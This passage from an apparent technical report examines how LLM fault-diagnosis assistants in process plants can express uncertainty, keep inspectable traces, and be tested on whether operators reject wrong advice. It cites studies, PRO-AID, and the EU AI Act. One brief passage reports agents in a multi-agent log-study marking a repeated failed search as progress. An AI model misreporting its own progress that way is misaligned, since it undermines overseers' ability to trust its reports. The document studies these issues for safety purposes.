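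The hedges were random, so they appeared as often on right answers as on wrong ones. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. The 8.4-point gain outweighs the 3.0-point loss when half the answers are wrong, but the two cancel out when the AI is right about 74% of the time. Above that, random hedges do more harm than good. For the general hedge, the break-even point is about 57%. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a vendor shouldn't add "I'm not sure" to a fairly accurate assistant's messages unless the hedge tracks the real chance of error.

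Readers also have to believe that a hedge refers to the case at hand. Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had trouble with that particular question. A few attributed the hedges to other motives, such as avoiding liability. Operators who see the same caveat on every message might well attribute it to such motives too.

In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can tell from an LLM's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. They recruited 301 people online in the United States, most of whom had no expertise in the subjects of the questions. The participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct.

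The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information in the token probabilities did not reach them. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", and the analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

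The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's token probability, for example "I am not sure" when the probability was low. For these responses, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing answers, so nobody in the experiment used a system that consistently matched its wording to its token probability.

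Despite their better judgments, participants whose explanations matched the model's confidence chose the right answer no more often on the multiple-choice questions, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. An operator can check the plant's flow meter, but first has to know that flow is the reading to check, and "I am not sure" doesn't include that information.

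Small differences in wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". A plant that uses words for confidence should define a short list of phrases, tie each to a range of measured accuracy, and show operators the list.

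Numbers avoid that ambiguity, but people can misread them. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which displaying an AI system's numerical confidence improved people's performance, and other research in which even experts misread numbers and charts of uncertainty. Mehdiyev and colleagues discussed their display of predicted production times with a factory manager and a production manager in a one-hour interview. Both liked the chart of possible times and singled out the written explanation beside it as a strong safeguard against misreading. However, production planning allows far more time than responding to rising pressure. None of these studies compared words with numbers for operators who had to respond to a fault.

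### Declining to answer, and naming alternatives

An assistant can also withhold a diagnosis when its confidence is low. Two figures describe the result:

coverage = cases in which the assistant gives a diagnosis ÷ all cases

error rate = wrong diagnoses given ÷ diagnoses given

If the assistant that states 80% for 30 diagnoses and 30% for 20 shows all 50, coverage is 100% and the error rate is 40%. If it shows only those at 80%, coverage falls to 60% and the error rate to 20%. The operator avoids 14 wrong diagnoses but also loses 6 right ones. With an assistant that states 80% every time, a threshold can't make this trade-off, because it would keep all the diagnoses or none.

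A system can easily achieve a low error rate by answering only the obvious cases, so vendors should report the error rate together with coverage, the fraction of cases the system answers. A "Not enough data" label like Condition Insight's may do little harm when a maintenance planner can look at the machine next week. But an operator with 18 minutes to a trip loses time by opening a message that contains no diagnosis, and after enough of these may stop opening the messages. An assessor should check what fraction of the withheld diagnoses would have been right, and whether the data were in fact insufficient.

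A refusal doesn't always reflect uncertainty. Most of the refusals that ffrench-Constant and colleagues recorded on questions about the wording of books concerned copyright. They also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark which found that training a model to reason can make it worse at declining questions it can't answer. So a developer who switches to a stronger reasoning model should measure coverage and error again.

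The assistant can often narrow down the causes without being able to choose between them, and a ranked list preserves that information. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, the true fault was always among the top three diagnoses but not always first. Listing all three would have been safer than giving a single diagnosis, though the operator would have had more to check.

The length of the list can vary with the doubt. A prediction set is a list that should contain the true answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. One way to build it, called conformal prediction, works as follows:

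1. Take 50 past cases with a confirmed cause that the developers didn't use to build the assistant.
2. Record the probability that the assistant gave to the true cause in each case.
3. Sort these probabilities and find the fifth lowest. Suppose it is 12%.
4. In each new case, list every cause with a probability of at least 12%.

If the assistant gives 55% to fouling, 30% to loss of cooling water, 8% to a blocked vent and 7% to a faulty pressure sensor, the operator sees the first two. If fouling had 95%, the operator would see only that. The probabilities don't have to be well calibrated for this to work, because the threshold comes from past results. But poor probabilities make the lists longer, and a list of eight causes helps the operator little more than "not enough data" would.

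The 90% is also an average over all cases, so the lists could nearly always be right for common faults and usually wrong for a rare one. The guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ from the 50 old ones, for example after the plant changes its feedstock. An assistant needs another way to detect such cases.

### Warning that a case is out of scope

*Trustworthiness of Digital-Twin-based Automation Technology in Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Athe, Cittadino and colleagues, 2025) describes NAMAC, a system that recommends actions to reactor operators. Developers train its digital twins on a limited range of conditions to estimate the plant's present state and predict what it will do next. A separate component, the discrepancy checker, signals uncertainty by alerting the operator when the plant is outside that range.

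Earlier versions of the checker used fixed rules about the digital twins' limits, but Athe and colleagues say that these rules covered only some of the limits and explained little. The column shows how such rules could miss an unfamiliar case. Suppose the developers' data include winter months when the valve was half shut and the flow fell to 130 m³/h. A flow of 140 m³/h and a fully open valve are then each within the known range, but the data never contain the two together. Separate rules for flow and valve position would not raise an alert, so the checker would need to test the combination.

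The project's newer work adds an LLM to explain why the system recommends an action. The first attempt combined retrieval with further training on project material. The current one uses a knowledge graph (a database of plant items and the relationships between them) to compensate for the LLM's weak reasoning and tendency to invent facts. The published account is an extended abstract that gives no rates of missed or false alerts, and no operators tested the explanations, so it supports the design only as a sensible idea.

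An alert about scope also has to be rare enough for operators to notice it. Unfamiliar situations are uncommon, so if the checker wrongly flagged one ordinary case in ten, most of its alerts could be false, and it could become another nuisance alarm.

### Inside the rationale or apart from it

The assistant can include a warning in its rationale or display it separately. Kim and colleagues favour hedges within the answer because users may overlook information at the side of the screen or in training material. They tested only that kind of hedge, so their results don't show whether a separate warning would work better.

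Two findings suggest keeping statements of uncertainty separate from explanations. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people were more confident when a reason followed the statement of uncertainty than when the statement stood alone, though the reason didn't help them judge the answer. The reason seems to have weakened the statement's effect. In the household-electricity experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, LLM readers missed more abnormal inputs when a fluent explanation accompanied the data. Neither experiment compared an embedded warning with a separate one, and neither involved operators.

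Until someone makes that comparison, it is reasonable to place each warning according to its source. Ordinary software can detect a doubtful sensor, an unfamiliar combination of readings or an important reading missing from the prompt. It should display these warnings itself, above the rationale, so that the LLM cannot soften or omit them. Doubt between two causes belongs in the rationale, because the operator needs to see which evidence fits both causes and which would distinguish them.

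### A usable message for the column

Suppose the software never passed the water flow to the LLM. A list of decisive readings for high overhead pressure, prepared by an engineer, would let the software notice the gap. The operator might then see:

> This diagnosis does not take cooling-water flow into account. The rising pressure and fully open water valve fit either a fouled condenser or a loss of cooling water. Check the cooling-water flow now. If it is near 220 m³/h, that points to fouling, so cut feed by 15%. If it is well below 220 m³/h, that points to a loss of cooling water, so check the pump and, if the pump has stopped, start the standby. At the present rate, the pressure will reach the trip point in 18 minutes.

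The software writes the first line of the message, and the LLM writes the rest. The message has no overall percentage because the operator can settle most of the doubt faster than they could interpret a percentage. If the plant wants to show a figure, it could add "Of 50 earlier diagnoses with this rating, 30 were right", which at least makes clear what the number counts. The advice to cut the feed now applies only if the flow reading supports fouling. The operator opens the flow trend, sees 140 m³/h with the valve fully open, and goes to the pump.

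## Inspecting how a recommendation was reached

The operator in the last example went to the right pump because software had placed a warning above the diagnosis. The software could do this only because an engineer had already listed cooling-water flow as a decisive reading. Nobody can write such a list for every fault, so operators also need a way to inspect how the model reached a recommendation when the message has no warning.

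The word "inspectable" tells buyers little about an assistant unless the vendor also states what people can open, who can open it and how long that takes. A complete log on the vendor's server may be useless to an operator with 18 minutes before an automatic shutdown, even if the vendor's engineers can open it.

### Reasoning text and records

The reasoning that the LLM wrote before its answer is the easiest thing to display, but it can omit whatever determined the diagnosis. Records from the surrounding software don't depend on the model's account of itself. They include the readings in the prompt, the passages that the search program returned, the results of tool calls, the outcome of each rule check, and the version of every component. For example, an operator might be reassured to read "The cooling system appears normal" in the LLM's reasoning, but could then check the prompt and find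 that it contained no reading for cooling-water flow.

Records show what the LLM received, but not which parts of it the LLM used. To find that out, an engineer still has to change the inputs in the stored prompt and run the model again.

The stored record for one recommendation, including the full prompt, is called its trace. During an event, the operator needs a short index to the prompt that shows which readings the diagnosis used, how old they are and whether an obvious one is missing. After a trip, an accident investigator may have days to read the full prompt, and wants to know why the reading was missing, whether the same gap affected other recommendations, and exactly what was on the operator's screen.

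### A trace of the column message

Suppose the software never passed the water flow to the LLM. The trace of the original message might then look like this:

| Time | Step | Stored record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:12:00 | Trigger | Overhead pressure 1.12 bar, rising 0.01 bar a minute |
| 14:12:01 | Equipment lookup | Instruments listed under the condenser: overhead pressure, water-valve position |
| 14:12:02 | Historian query | The last hour of readings from those two instruments |
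| 14:12:04 | Document search | March work order; high-pressure procedure, revision 7 |
| 14:12:05 | Prompt | The full text sent to the LLM |
| 14:12:11 | LLM output | "Fouled condenser, 80% confidence; cut feed by 15%" |
| 14:12:12 | Rule check | Feed cut within the permitted range: passed |
| – | Versions | Model, prompt template, document index and rules |

The quickest way for the operator to check the recommendation has two steps. The operator first presses a button beside the message to open a list headed "Readings used", which contains only the pressure and the valve position. Noticing that the flow is missing, the operator then opens the flow trend, which shows 140 m³/h through a fully open valve. This could take less than half a minute and doesn't require seeing the prompt.

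This method depends on the operator knowing what should be in the trace. A trace records what the software did, so it has no entry for a reading the software never requested. An inexperienced operator might look at the two readings, find both correct and accept the diagnosis.

An investigator working backwards would find that the prompt has no flow reading because the historian query didn't include the flow meter. The query left it out because the equipment database lists the meter under the pump instead of the condenser. Correcting that entry would fix every later message about this condenser. Without the equipment lookup in the trace, the investigator might have blamed the LLM.

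The trace should store the readings themselves as well as the query, because the same query would return different numbers if someone later corrected or compressed the historian's data. It should also store the passages from the procedure, since a later revision may replace them.

### Four measures

An assessor can begin with how much of the required record exists:

trace completeness = required items stored and readable ÷ items required

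The table has eight items, so if the system had failed to store the document passages and the versions, completeness would be 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. A complete trace can still record a poor diagnosis. The trace above scores 100%, although the LLM never received the decisive reading.

Next, the assessor can test whether the record is good enough to repeat the run:

replay success = replays that give the original diagnosis and action ÷ replays attempted

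A replay should count as successful if it gives the original diagnosis and action, even in different words, since LLMs choose words partly at random. Suppose an engineer tries to replay 20 old recommendations. Fifteen succeed, three give a different diagnosis or action, and two can't run because the vendor has withdrawn that version of the model. The success rate is 75%, but the engineer should report the two kinds of failure separately. The withdrawn model is a record-keeping problem, while the three different answers may mean that the assistant is inconsistent even when its inputs stay the same.

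The other two measures involve people. Time to verify a claim runs from opening the message to reaching a correct verdict. Assessors must include operators who never reach one. If five operators take 20, 40 and 300 seconds and two give up, the median is 300 seconds. Leaving out the two who gave up would lower it to 40 seconds and make a poor display look good.

For the last measure, the assessor plants an error in a message and records whether the operator finds it before the alarm or the trip:

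share found in time = planted errors found before the deadline ÷ planted errors shown

Suppose 20 operators each see the wrong fouling diagnosis in a simulator. Four (20%) find the error within three minutes, before the alarm, and a total of 13 (65%) find it within 18 minutes, before the trip. But an operator who finds the error in the seventeenth minute probably can't prevent the trip. If it takes five minutes to start the standby pump and reverse the pressure trend, operators have to find the error within 13 minutes. If 11 of them do, the share who find it in time falls to 55%.

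### Why the cost of checking matters

Whether an explanation helps at all may depend largely on how long an operator needs to verify the recommendation. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person check whether the AI is right. Their standard is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

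They illustrate the argument with a maze. An AI says that a route to the exit exists. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a route. Most explanations in published experiments instead list the features that influenced the AI, and such a list can look sensible even when the answer is wrong.

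Fok and Weld tabulate 29 experimental results by whether the explanations let people check the AI's answer and whether people and AI together did better than either alone (complementary performance). In 21, neither was true. Three more showed complementary performance, but people also achieved it when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. In the remaining five, both were true. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and the table doesn't report how long checking took. The five successes also came from tasks with answers that people could look up or work out, such as trivia questions and mazes.

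*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) directly tested how the effort of checking an AI's advice affects people's reliance on it. In five studies, 731 online participants tried to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates, with advice from a simulated AI that was usually 80% accurate. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

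A highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares. It made no difference in the smallest, where people could easily find the exit themselves. In the medium mazes it appeared to reduce overreliance, but the uncertainty was too wide to rule out no effect. When the AI gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up..."), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. The list contained the same information as the highlighted route but took more effort to check.

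In an exploratory study, the line showing the AI's route turned blue where it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, which suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

By this argument, an explanation would add little to an alarm about a single stopped pump and more to a high-level alarm on a tank with six flows. A linked trend should also work better than a paragraph describing it. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their task was low-stakes and that they gave the AI "perfect" explanations, in which the route visibly crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The column message has no such visible flaw, so an operator could quickly check everything it cites and still accept the wrong diagnosis.

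Fok and Weld's variation on the maze, in which the AI must say which of three exits has the shortest route, is more like the column case. They expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, but that drawing only the recommended route would not, because the person couldn't compare it with the others. They did not test this. For the column, the equivalent would be showing the flow expected under fouling and the flow expected under loss of cooling water next to the actual reading.

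They also conclude that for a single decision, an explanation people can check is more valuable than a faithful one. That is reasonable for the operator, who needs the right pump running, but an investigator who has to prevent the next wrong diagnosis still needs to know what caused this one.

### PRO-AID: a diagnosis that can be recomputed

One way to make checking cheaper is to take the diagnosis away from the LLM. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States did this by connecting an LLM to PRO-AID, a diagnostic program based on physics. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, describe how it works:

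1. Engineers write equations for the healthy plant from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and fit them to plant data.
2. PRO-AID puts current readings into each equation. The difference between the two sides is called a residual, and it should be close to zero.
3. A statistical test decides whether a residual is too large to be measurement noise.
4. Each fault disturbs a known set of residuals, called its signature. PRO-AID compares the active residuals with these signatures and infers the fault.
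5. A Python program called the Symbolic Engine keeps a graph of the links between residuals, faults, components and sensors, and selects the information that the LLM will receive.
6. The LLM, GPT-4 in this version, puts the diagnosis into words and answers the operator's questions.

Where the plant has no sensor, PRO-AID can calculate the missing value from other readings. The result, called a virtual sensor, is only as reliable as the instruments and components it depends on.

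An invented version for the column needs two residuals. The first is the flow that the open valve should pass with the pump running (220 m³/h) minus the measured flow (140 m³/h), or 80 m³/h. The second compares the heat the water carries away with the heat a clean condenser should transfer at the measured flow.

| Fault | Flow residual | Heat residual |
|---|---|---|
| Fouled condenser | Near zero | Large |
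| Failed cooling-water pump | Large | Near zero |
| Flow meter reading too low | Large | Large |

With a flow residual of 80 and a heat residual near zero, the program would identify the pump as the fault. An operator could check that by opening two calculations. But the method can't distinguish some faults. For example, a fouled condenser and a failed pump together would give the same pattern as a faulty flow meter, so the engineers would need a third equation to tell the two cases apart.

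Dave and colleagues demonstrated the system on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. Staff added 10 °C to the output of temperature sensor TC 117. About a minute later, five residuals became active, and together they matched a fault in that sensor. The LLM named the right sensor and listed the residuals and instruments involved. It then answered a question about why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, and commented on the data from TC 117 and a healthy sensor.

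The answers also show why an operator needs access to the stored graph behind the LLM's text. The text stated that the other faults would have activated different residuals, but didn't identify those residuals. It listed seven of those faults and skipped the label F5 without explanation. It described the healthy sensor's readings as becoming less consistent, then correctly concluded that the sensor was working normally. Its list of instruments to examine left out the virtual sensors that appear in the same answer. An operator could resolve most of these points from the graph, but not from the text.

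The demonstration shows that the parts can work together on one planted fault in a real facility, but it gives no error rate over many faults or questions. The facility's operators planted the fault, but the paper reports no test of whether they understood the explanations or made better decisions with them. The equations also depend on an accurate description of the plant. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the system builds its digital plant from the piping and instrumentation diagram, so an outdated diagram could cause errors in both the diagnosis and the explanation.

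### Follow-up questions to the same model

PRO-AID lets an operator ask any question, and Dave and colleagues include this in their definition of explainability. But when given a follow-up question, the LLM may only produce a justification of its first answer, because the diagnosis is by then part of its input. PRO-AID can keep earlier answers in the LLM's input, which makes conversation possible but also keeps any mistakes in those answers.

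Fok and Weld add that interactive explanations take time and can reinforce people's biases. But two of the five successes in their table involved interactive explanations, so conversation can help. How much it would help with the column probably depends on where each answer comes from.

| Operator's question | Best source for the answer |
|---|---|
| What is the cooling-water flow? | The historian, displayed as a trend |
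| Did the assistant have that reading? | The trace |
| What would it diagnose with the flow included? | A new run that starts without the old answer |
| Are you sure it's fouling? | The LLM alone, so the answer is weak evidence |

*Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes a system that sends some questions to diagnostic tools and answers others by adding stored knowledge to the LLM's prompt. An engineer can recompute a tool's result, but an answer based on stored knowledge depends on how the LLM interpreted the text. The screen should therefore show the operator which method produced the answer.

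A plant can measure how much an assistant's first answer biases its later ones. The assessor takes a conversation that already contains the wrong fouling diagnosis, adds the flow reading and asks for the cause, then gives the same readings to a fresh session. If the answer is loss of cooling water in 16 of 20 fresh sessions but only six of 20 runs of the continued conversation, the earlier answer is biasing the later ones. A second model might not share the bias, but it would still miss the fault if it received the same incomplete prompt.

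### Layered summaries for investigators

Traces grow quickly when an assistant consists of several LLM programs, or agents, that pass work to each other. For *DiLLS*, Sheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight developers of such systems, who described reading long, unstructured logs and taking notes to reconstruct what had happened. The researchers then built a tool that arranges a log in three layers. The top layer shows each plan and whether its parts succeeded, the middle layer shows the steps within one part, and the bottom layer holds the original log.

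For the column, the top layer might show "Collect readings: completed". Opening it would show two historian queries, and opening either query would show the numbers it returned. "Completed" would be misleading here, because the queries finished but neither included the flow.

Sheng and colleagues tested the tool with 12 developers of multi-agent systems. Each spent up to 20 minutes diagnosing one failed task with the layered summaries and another with a plain chronological log. The tasks were research questions, such as finding a figure in a scientific paper. Developers reported an average of 3.67 failures with the summaries and 2.25 with the log. Their average confidence was also higher with the summaries, at 4.50 out of 5 compared with 3.42, and they reported less mental effort.

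The developers also agreed with one another more when they used the summaries. Three people examined each case under each condition, and all three reported 58% of the failures found with the summaries, compared with 20% of those found with the log. The summaries may have helped everyone see the real problems, or the tool's failure markers may have directed everyone to the same places. Sheng and colleagues asked participants to give evidence for each failure, but had no list of true failures to compare the reports with, so the higher count may include mistaken ones.

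Some of what the summaries reported came from the agents' assessments of their own progress. In one case, the agents marked a repeated, unsuccessful search as progress. A participant noticed the mistake by opening the details, which is a good reason to keep the original log one click away.

These results come from software developers who knew the final answer was wrong and were looking for the cause. Plant operators don't know in advance whether a recommendation is wrong, and 20 minutes is longer than the column has before it trips. The study is better evidence for giving layered traces to the engineers who investigate afterwards than to the operators.

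### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, will make some of this a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles bear directly on inspection:

| Article | Requirement for a high-risk system | Possible application to the column |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | The system must be able to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation | Keep the inputs, output and versions for each message |
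| 13, transparency | Users must be able to interpret the output, and must receive instructions covering matters such as accuracy, limitations and how to read the logs | State the measured accuracy of fouling diagnoses and the known gaps in sensor coverage |
| 14, human oversight | The design must let people understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it automatically, override it and stop it | Let the operator reject the feed cut and see which readings the diagnosis used |

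The right-hand column is an interpretation, since the articles don't mention prompts, retrieved passages or replay. They also don't set a maximum time for finding a missing reading. A vendor could therefore keep thorough logs under Article 12 that no operator could use during an event. Article 14 comes closest to requiring the operator's short view.

Whether an industrial assistant counts as high-risk depends on its purpose and setting. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can qualify. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, if that product must undergo an independent conformity assessment. It can also qualify if its use appears in Annex III. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that the annex's infrastructure category covers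 safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An assistant that helps keep a gas network safe could therefore qualify, but ordinary chemical plants aren't on that list.

Both routes can depend on the meaning of "safety component", which the EU narrowed in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* excludes systems used only for the non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance or performance optimisation, but includes systems whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The amendment left Articles 12 to 14 unchanged.

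A vendor might argue that the column assistant only helps operators diagnose faults and maintain production, and that the independent trip protects people if the advice is wrong. That argument would be much weaker if the vendor sold the assistant as a way to prevent dangerous overpressure. According to Cuatrecasas, another law firm, human involvement doesn't rule out high-risk status under the European Commission's draft guidelines, so having an operator approve each action would not by itself exempt the assistant. The Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding, and the draft predates the amendment by about two months.

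The amendment also postponed the duties from the general date of 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Section A of Annex I (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For machinery, the Commission must also write requirements for high-risk AI safety components into the Machinery Regulation. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that these requirements must reflect the AI Act's key obligations. A plant that buys an assistant before the duties apply would have to ask for traces and replay in its contract with the vendor.

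## Testing operators with right and wrong recommendations

Operators given a clear rationale, sound evidence links and a list of the readings used may still accept a wrong diagnosis, so assessors have to watch them decide. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

### What trust ratings and acceptance rates leave out

Trust is an attitude, and an operator's actions may not match it. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) uses a common definition of trust as the belief that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An operator might give the column assistant the highest trust rating and still check the water flow, while another might distrust it but cut the feed anyway because there is no time to check.

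An acceptance rate counts acceptances of right and wrong recommendations together. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right, an operator who accepts 80 could have accepted all 80 right ones, or 60 right ones and all 20 wrong ones.

A test that contains only right recommendations has the same weakness, because an operator who accepts everything unread scores 100%. One planted error is not enough either. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 participants saw an LLM's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third answer, and rated their trust in the model and the reliability of each answer. That design suits a study of how trust recovers after a mistake, but a person who sees one error can accept only 0% or 100% of the errors, so the result is a poor measure of how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

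### Separating judgement from willingness to accept

Signal detection theory provides two measures. One is sensitivity, the d′ that appeared earlier in the experiment with abnormal electricity data. The other is response bias, c, which shows how readily the operator accepts recommendations of either kind:

d′ = z(share of right ones accepted) − z(share of wrong ones accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right ones accepted) + z(share of wrong ones accepted)]

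As before, z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the operator can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting recommendations, and a positive c means the operator leans towards rejecting them.

In this invented example, one operator judges 20 right and 20 wrong recommendations without explanations, then an equally difficult set with them.

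| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 65% | 77.5% |
| Correct decisions | 65% | 62.5% |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| c | −0.42 | −0.83 |

With explanations, d′ is 1.282 − 0.385, or 0.90, and c is −½ × (1.282 + 0.385), or −0.83. The operator distinguishes right from wrong recommendations about as well as before, so the explanations mainly made the operator more willing to accept them. A vendor who measured only acceptance would report a gain of 12.5 percentage points. Longer explanations had much the same effect in the online study by Steyvers and colleagues.

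The share of correct decisions depends on the mix of right and wrong recommendations. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time and the operator behaves as in the test. In 100 recommendations, the operator would make 77 correct decisions without explanations and 84.5 with them. With explanations, the operator wrongly rejects 9 fewer right recommendations but accepts 1.5 more wrong ones. The explanations are therefore worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation is less than six times as harmful as rejecting a right one. For the column, an unnecessary rejection might take a few minutes of checking, while accepting the fouling diagnosis could end in a trip, so the ratio may well be higher than six.

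Results from one operator are also imprecise. The 0.05 difference in d′ has a 95% margin of about 1.25 either way. Even the 0.41 shift in c has a margin of about 0.63, so it could be due to chance. If ten operators of similar ability showed the same pattern, the margins would shrink to about 0.40 and 0.20. Ten operators would then be enough to establish the shift in willingness, but might still be too few to detect a modest gain in sensitivity.

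If an operator accepts all 20 right recommendations, z is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a case to the number accepted and one to the total, giving 20.5 out of 21. The formulas for d′ and c assume that the evidence is equally variable for right and wrong recommendations. If it isn't, a change in willingness can look like a change in sensitivity. Assessors should therefore publish the four counts along with d′ and c.

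### Idaho National Laboratory's work on trust

In *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), researchers at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, propose this approach for comparing users' trust in LLMs at nuclear plants with the models' trustworthiness. They warn against using unreliable LLMs and failing to use reliable ones, which correspond to accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones. The paper's abstract reports no data.

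Yamani and colleagues also report no new data. They reviewed 41 papers and grouped them by four influences on trust: the system's trustworthiness (21 papers), its performance (nine), the operator's skill (five) and perceived risk (six). In one experiment they cite, people made more accurate decisions when the risk was higher but spent longer verifying the automation's answers. In another, people trusted and used the automation less when the risk was higher. A test with nothing at stake may therefore be a poor guide to how operators behave in a control room. Yamani and colleagues said they were running experiments on colour-coded confidence and comparing university students with INL employees.

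INL's data from plant staff come from *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (2024). Walker, Lin and colleagues studied VIPER, software that diagnoses faults in the pumps and water system that cool a nuclear plant's condensers. One of those faults is fouling, much as in the column. Machine-learning models diagnose the faults, and a separate LLM answers users' questions in a help tab.

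The help tab shades the LLM's text to show how confident an automatic fact-checking method is in it. That method had an accuracy of about 0.7 when measured against human evaluations. A test of the shading should therefore include false statements that the software marks as reliable, since operators may stop checking them.

Walker and colleagues ran two studies. At a two-day company expo, they demonstrated VIPER for two to five minutes at a time and asked staff four short questions. Between 14 and 24 people answered each question. Seven people with some nuclear maintenance experience then took part in a longer usability study. They explored the interface for ten minutes by telling a researcher where to click, discussed a fouling case, and answered questions about the design.

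The seven also filled in two standard questionnaires, each with scales from 1 to 20. On the NASA Task Load Index, which measures workload, they rated mental demand 7.0 on average. On the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, they rated the available information 16.0 on average. Six of the seven correctly stated the diagnosis shown on the screen. These results suggest that people could use the interface without much strain, but neither study tested whether they would reject a wrong diagnosis.

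At the expo, the researchers also asked people which of two possible experiments mattered more. Seven chose one on whether more information increases trust, and five chose one on whether the diagnosis helps people make decisions. The experiment on decisions would be more useful for safety, because more information could raise trust in wrong diagnoses as much as in right ones, and both increases would count as success in the trust experiment.

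Another INL proposal has users enter their own diagnosis before the software shows its diagnosis. Trust should then grow as the two match more often. Recording the unaided diagnosis is a good idea, but a match doesn't prove that either is right. An operator who has looked only at the column's pressure and valve position might also say "fouling". Assessors could compare both diagnoses with the true fault, then count how often the software's diagnosis led operators to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a right answer.

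### Alarm response in a simulated formaldehyde plant

A larger experiment shows how much an assessor can measure without asking operators for ratings. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues had 92 participants run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 and analysed data from 87.

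Amazu and colleagues compared four groups with different levels of support. The first had basic controls and paper procedures. The second also had alarm rationalisation, which filtered out less important alarms. The third had the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus an AI decision aid that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and listed recovery steps. The study did not test LLM explanations or compare groups given right and wrong advice.

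Each participant faced three faults. In two, they had to restore the pressure in a methanol tank. In the third, a cooling problem threatened to overheat the reactor and set off an alarm flood. Participants had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes, the same time the column has before it trips.

The simulator's logs supplied several measures that would also suit the column:

| Measure | In the formaldehyde plant | Possible equivalent for the column |
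|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Time until the participant switched the relevant control from automatic to manual | Time until the operator opens the water-flow trend or takes another first step |
| Response time | Time until the participant made the right adjustment | Time until the operator starts the standby pump |
| Recovery time | Time until the pressure alarm cleared | Time until the pressure starts to fall |
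| Accuracy | Distance between the participant's setting and the procedure's range | Distance between the feed rate chosen and the right one |
| Consequence | Five ranks, from safe to implosion or an overheated reactor | Normal operation, lost production or a trip |

The logs also counted alarms, how many of them participants silenced or acknowledged, and the screens and procedures they opened. Amazu and colleagues chose such data partly because eye trackers and caps that record brain activity are too intrusive for daily work. In an earlier study they cite, models classified workload from speech and control-system data with 61% accuracy for crews, and about 72% when trained on a single operator. To predict who would fail, Amazu and colleagues also used participants' own ratings of workload and situation awareness.

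Log counts can be hard to interpret. Amazu and colleagues say that acknowledging many alarms can show that a participant has not recognised the critical one, but elsewhere they treat a higher rate of acknowledgement as a sign of better alarm management. Similarly, a participant who opens many screens may be searching carefully or may be lost. An assessor should use these counts to help explain a good or bad outcome, not as scores.

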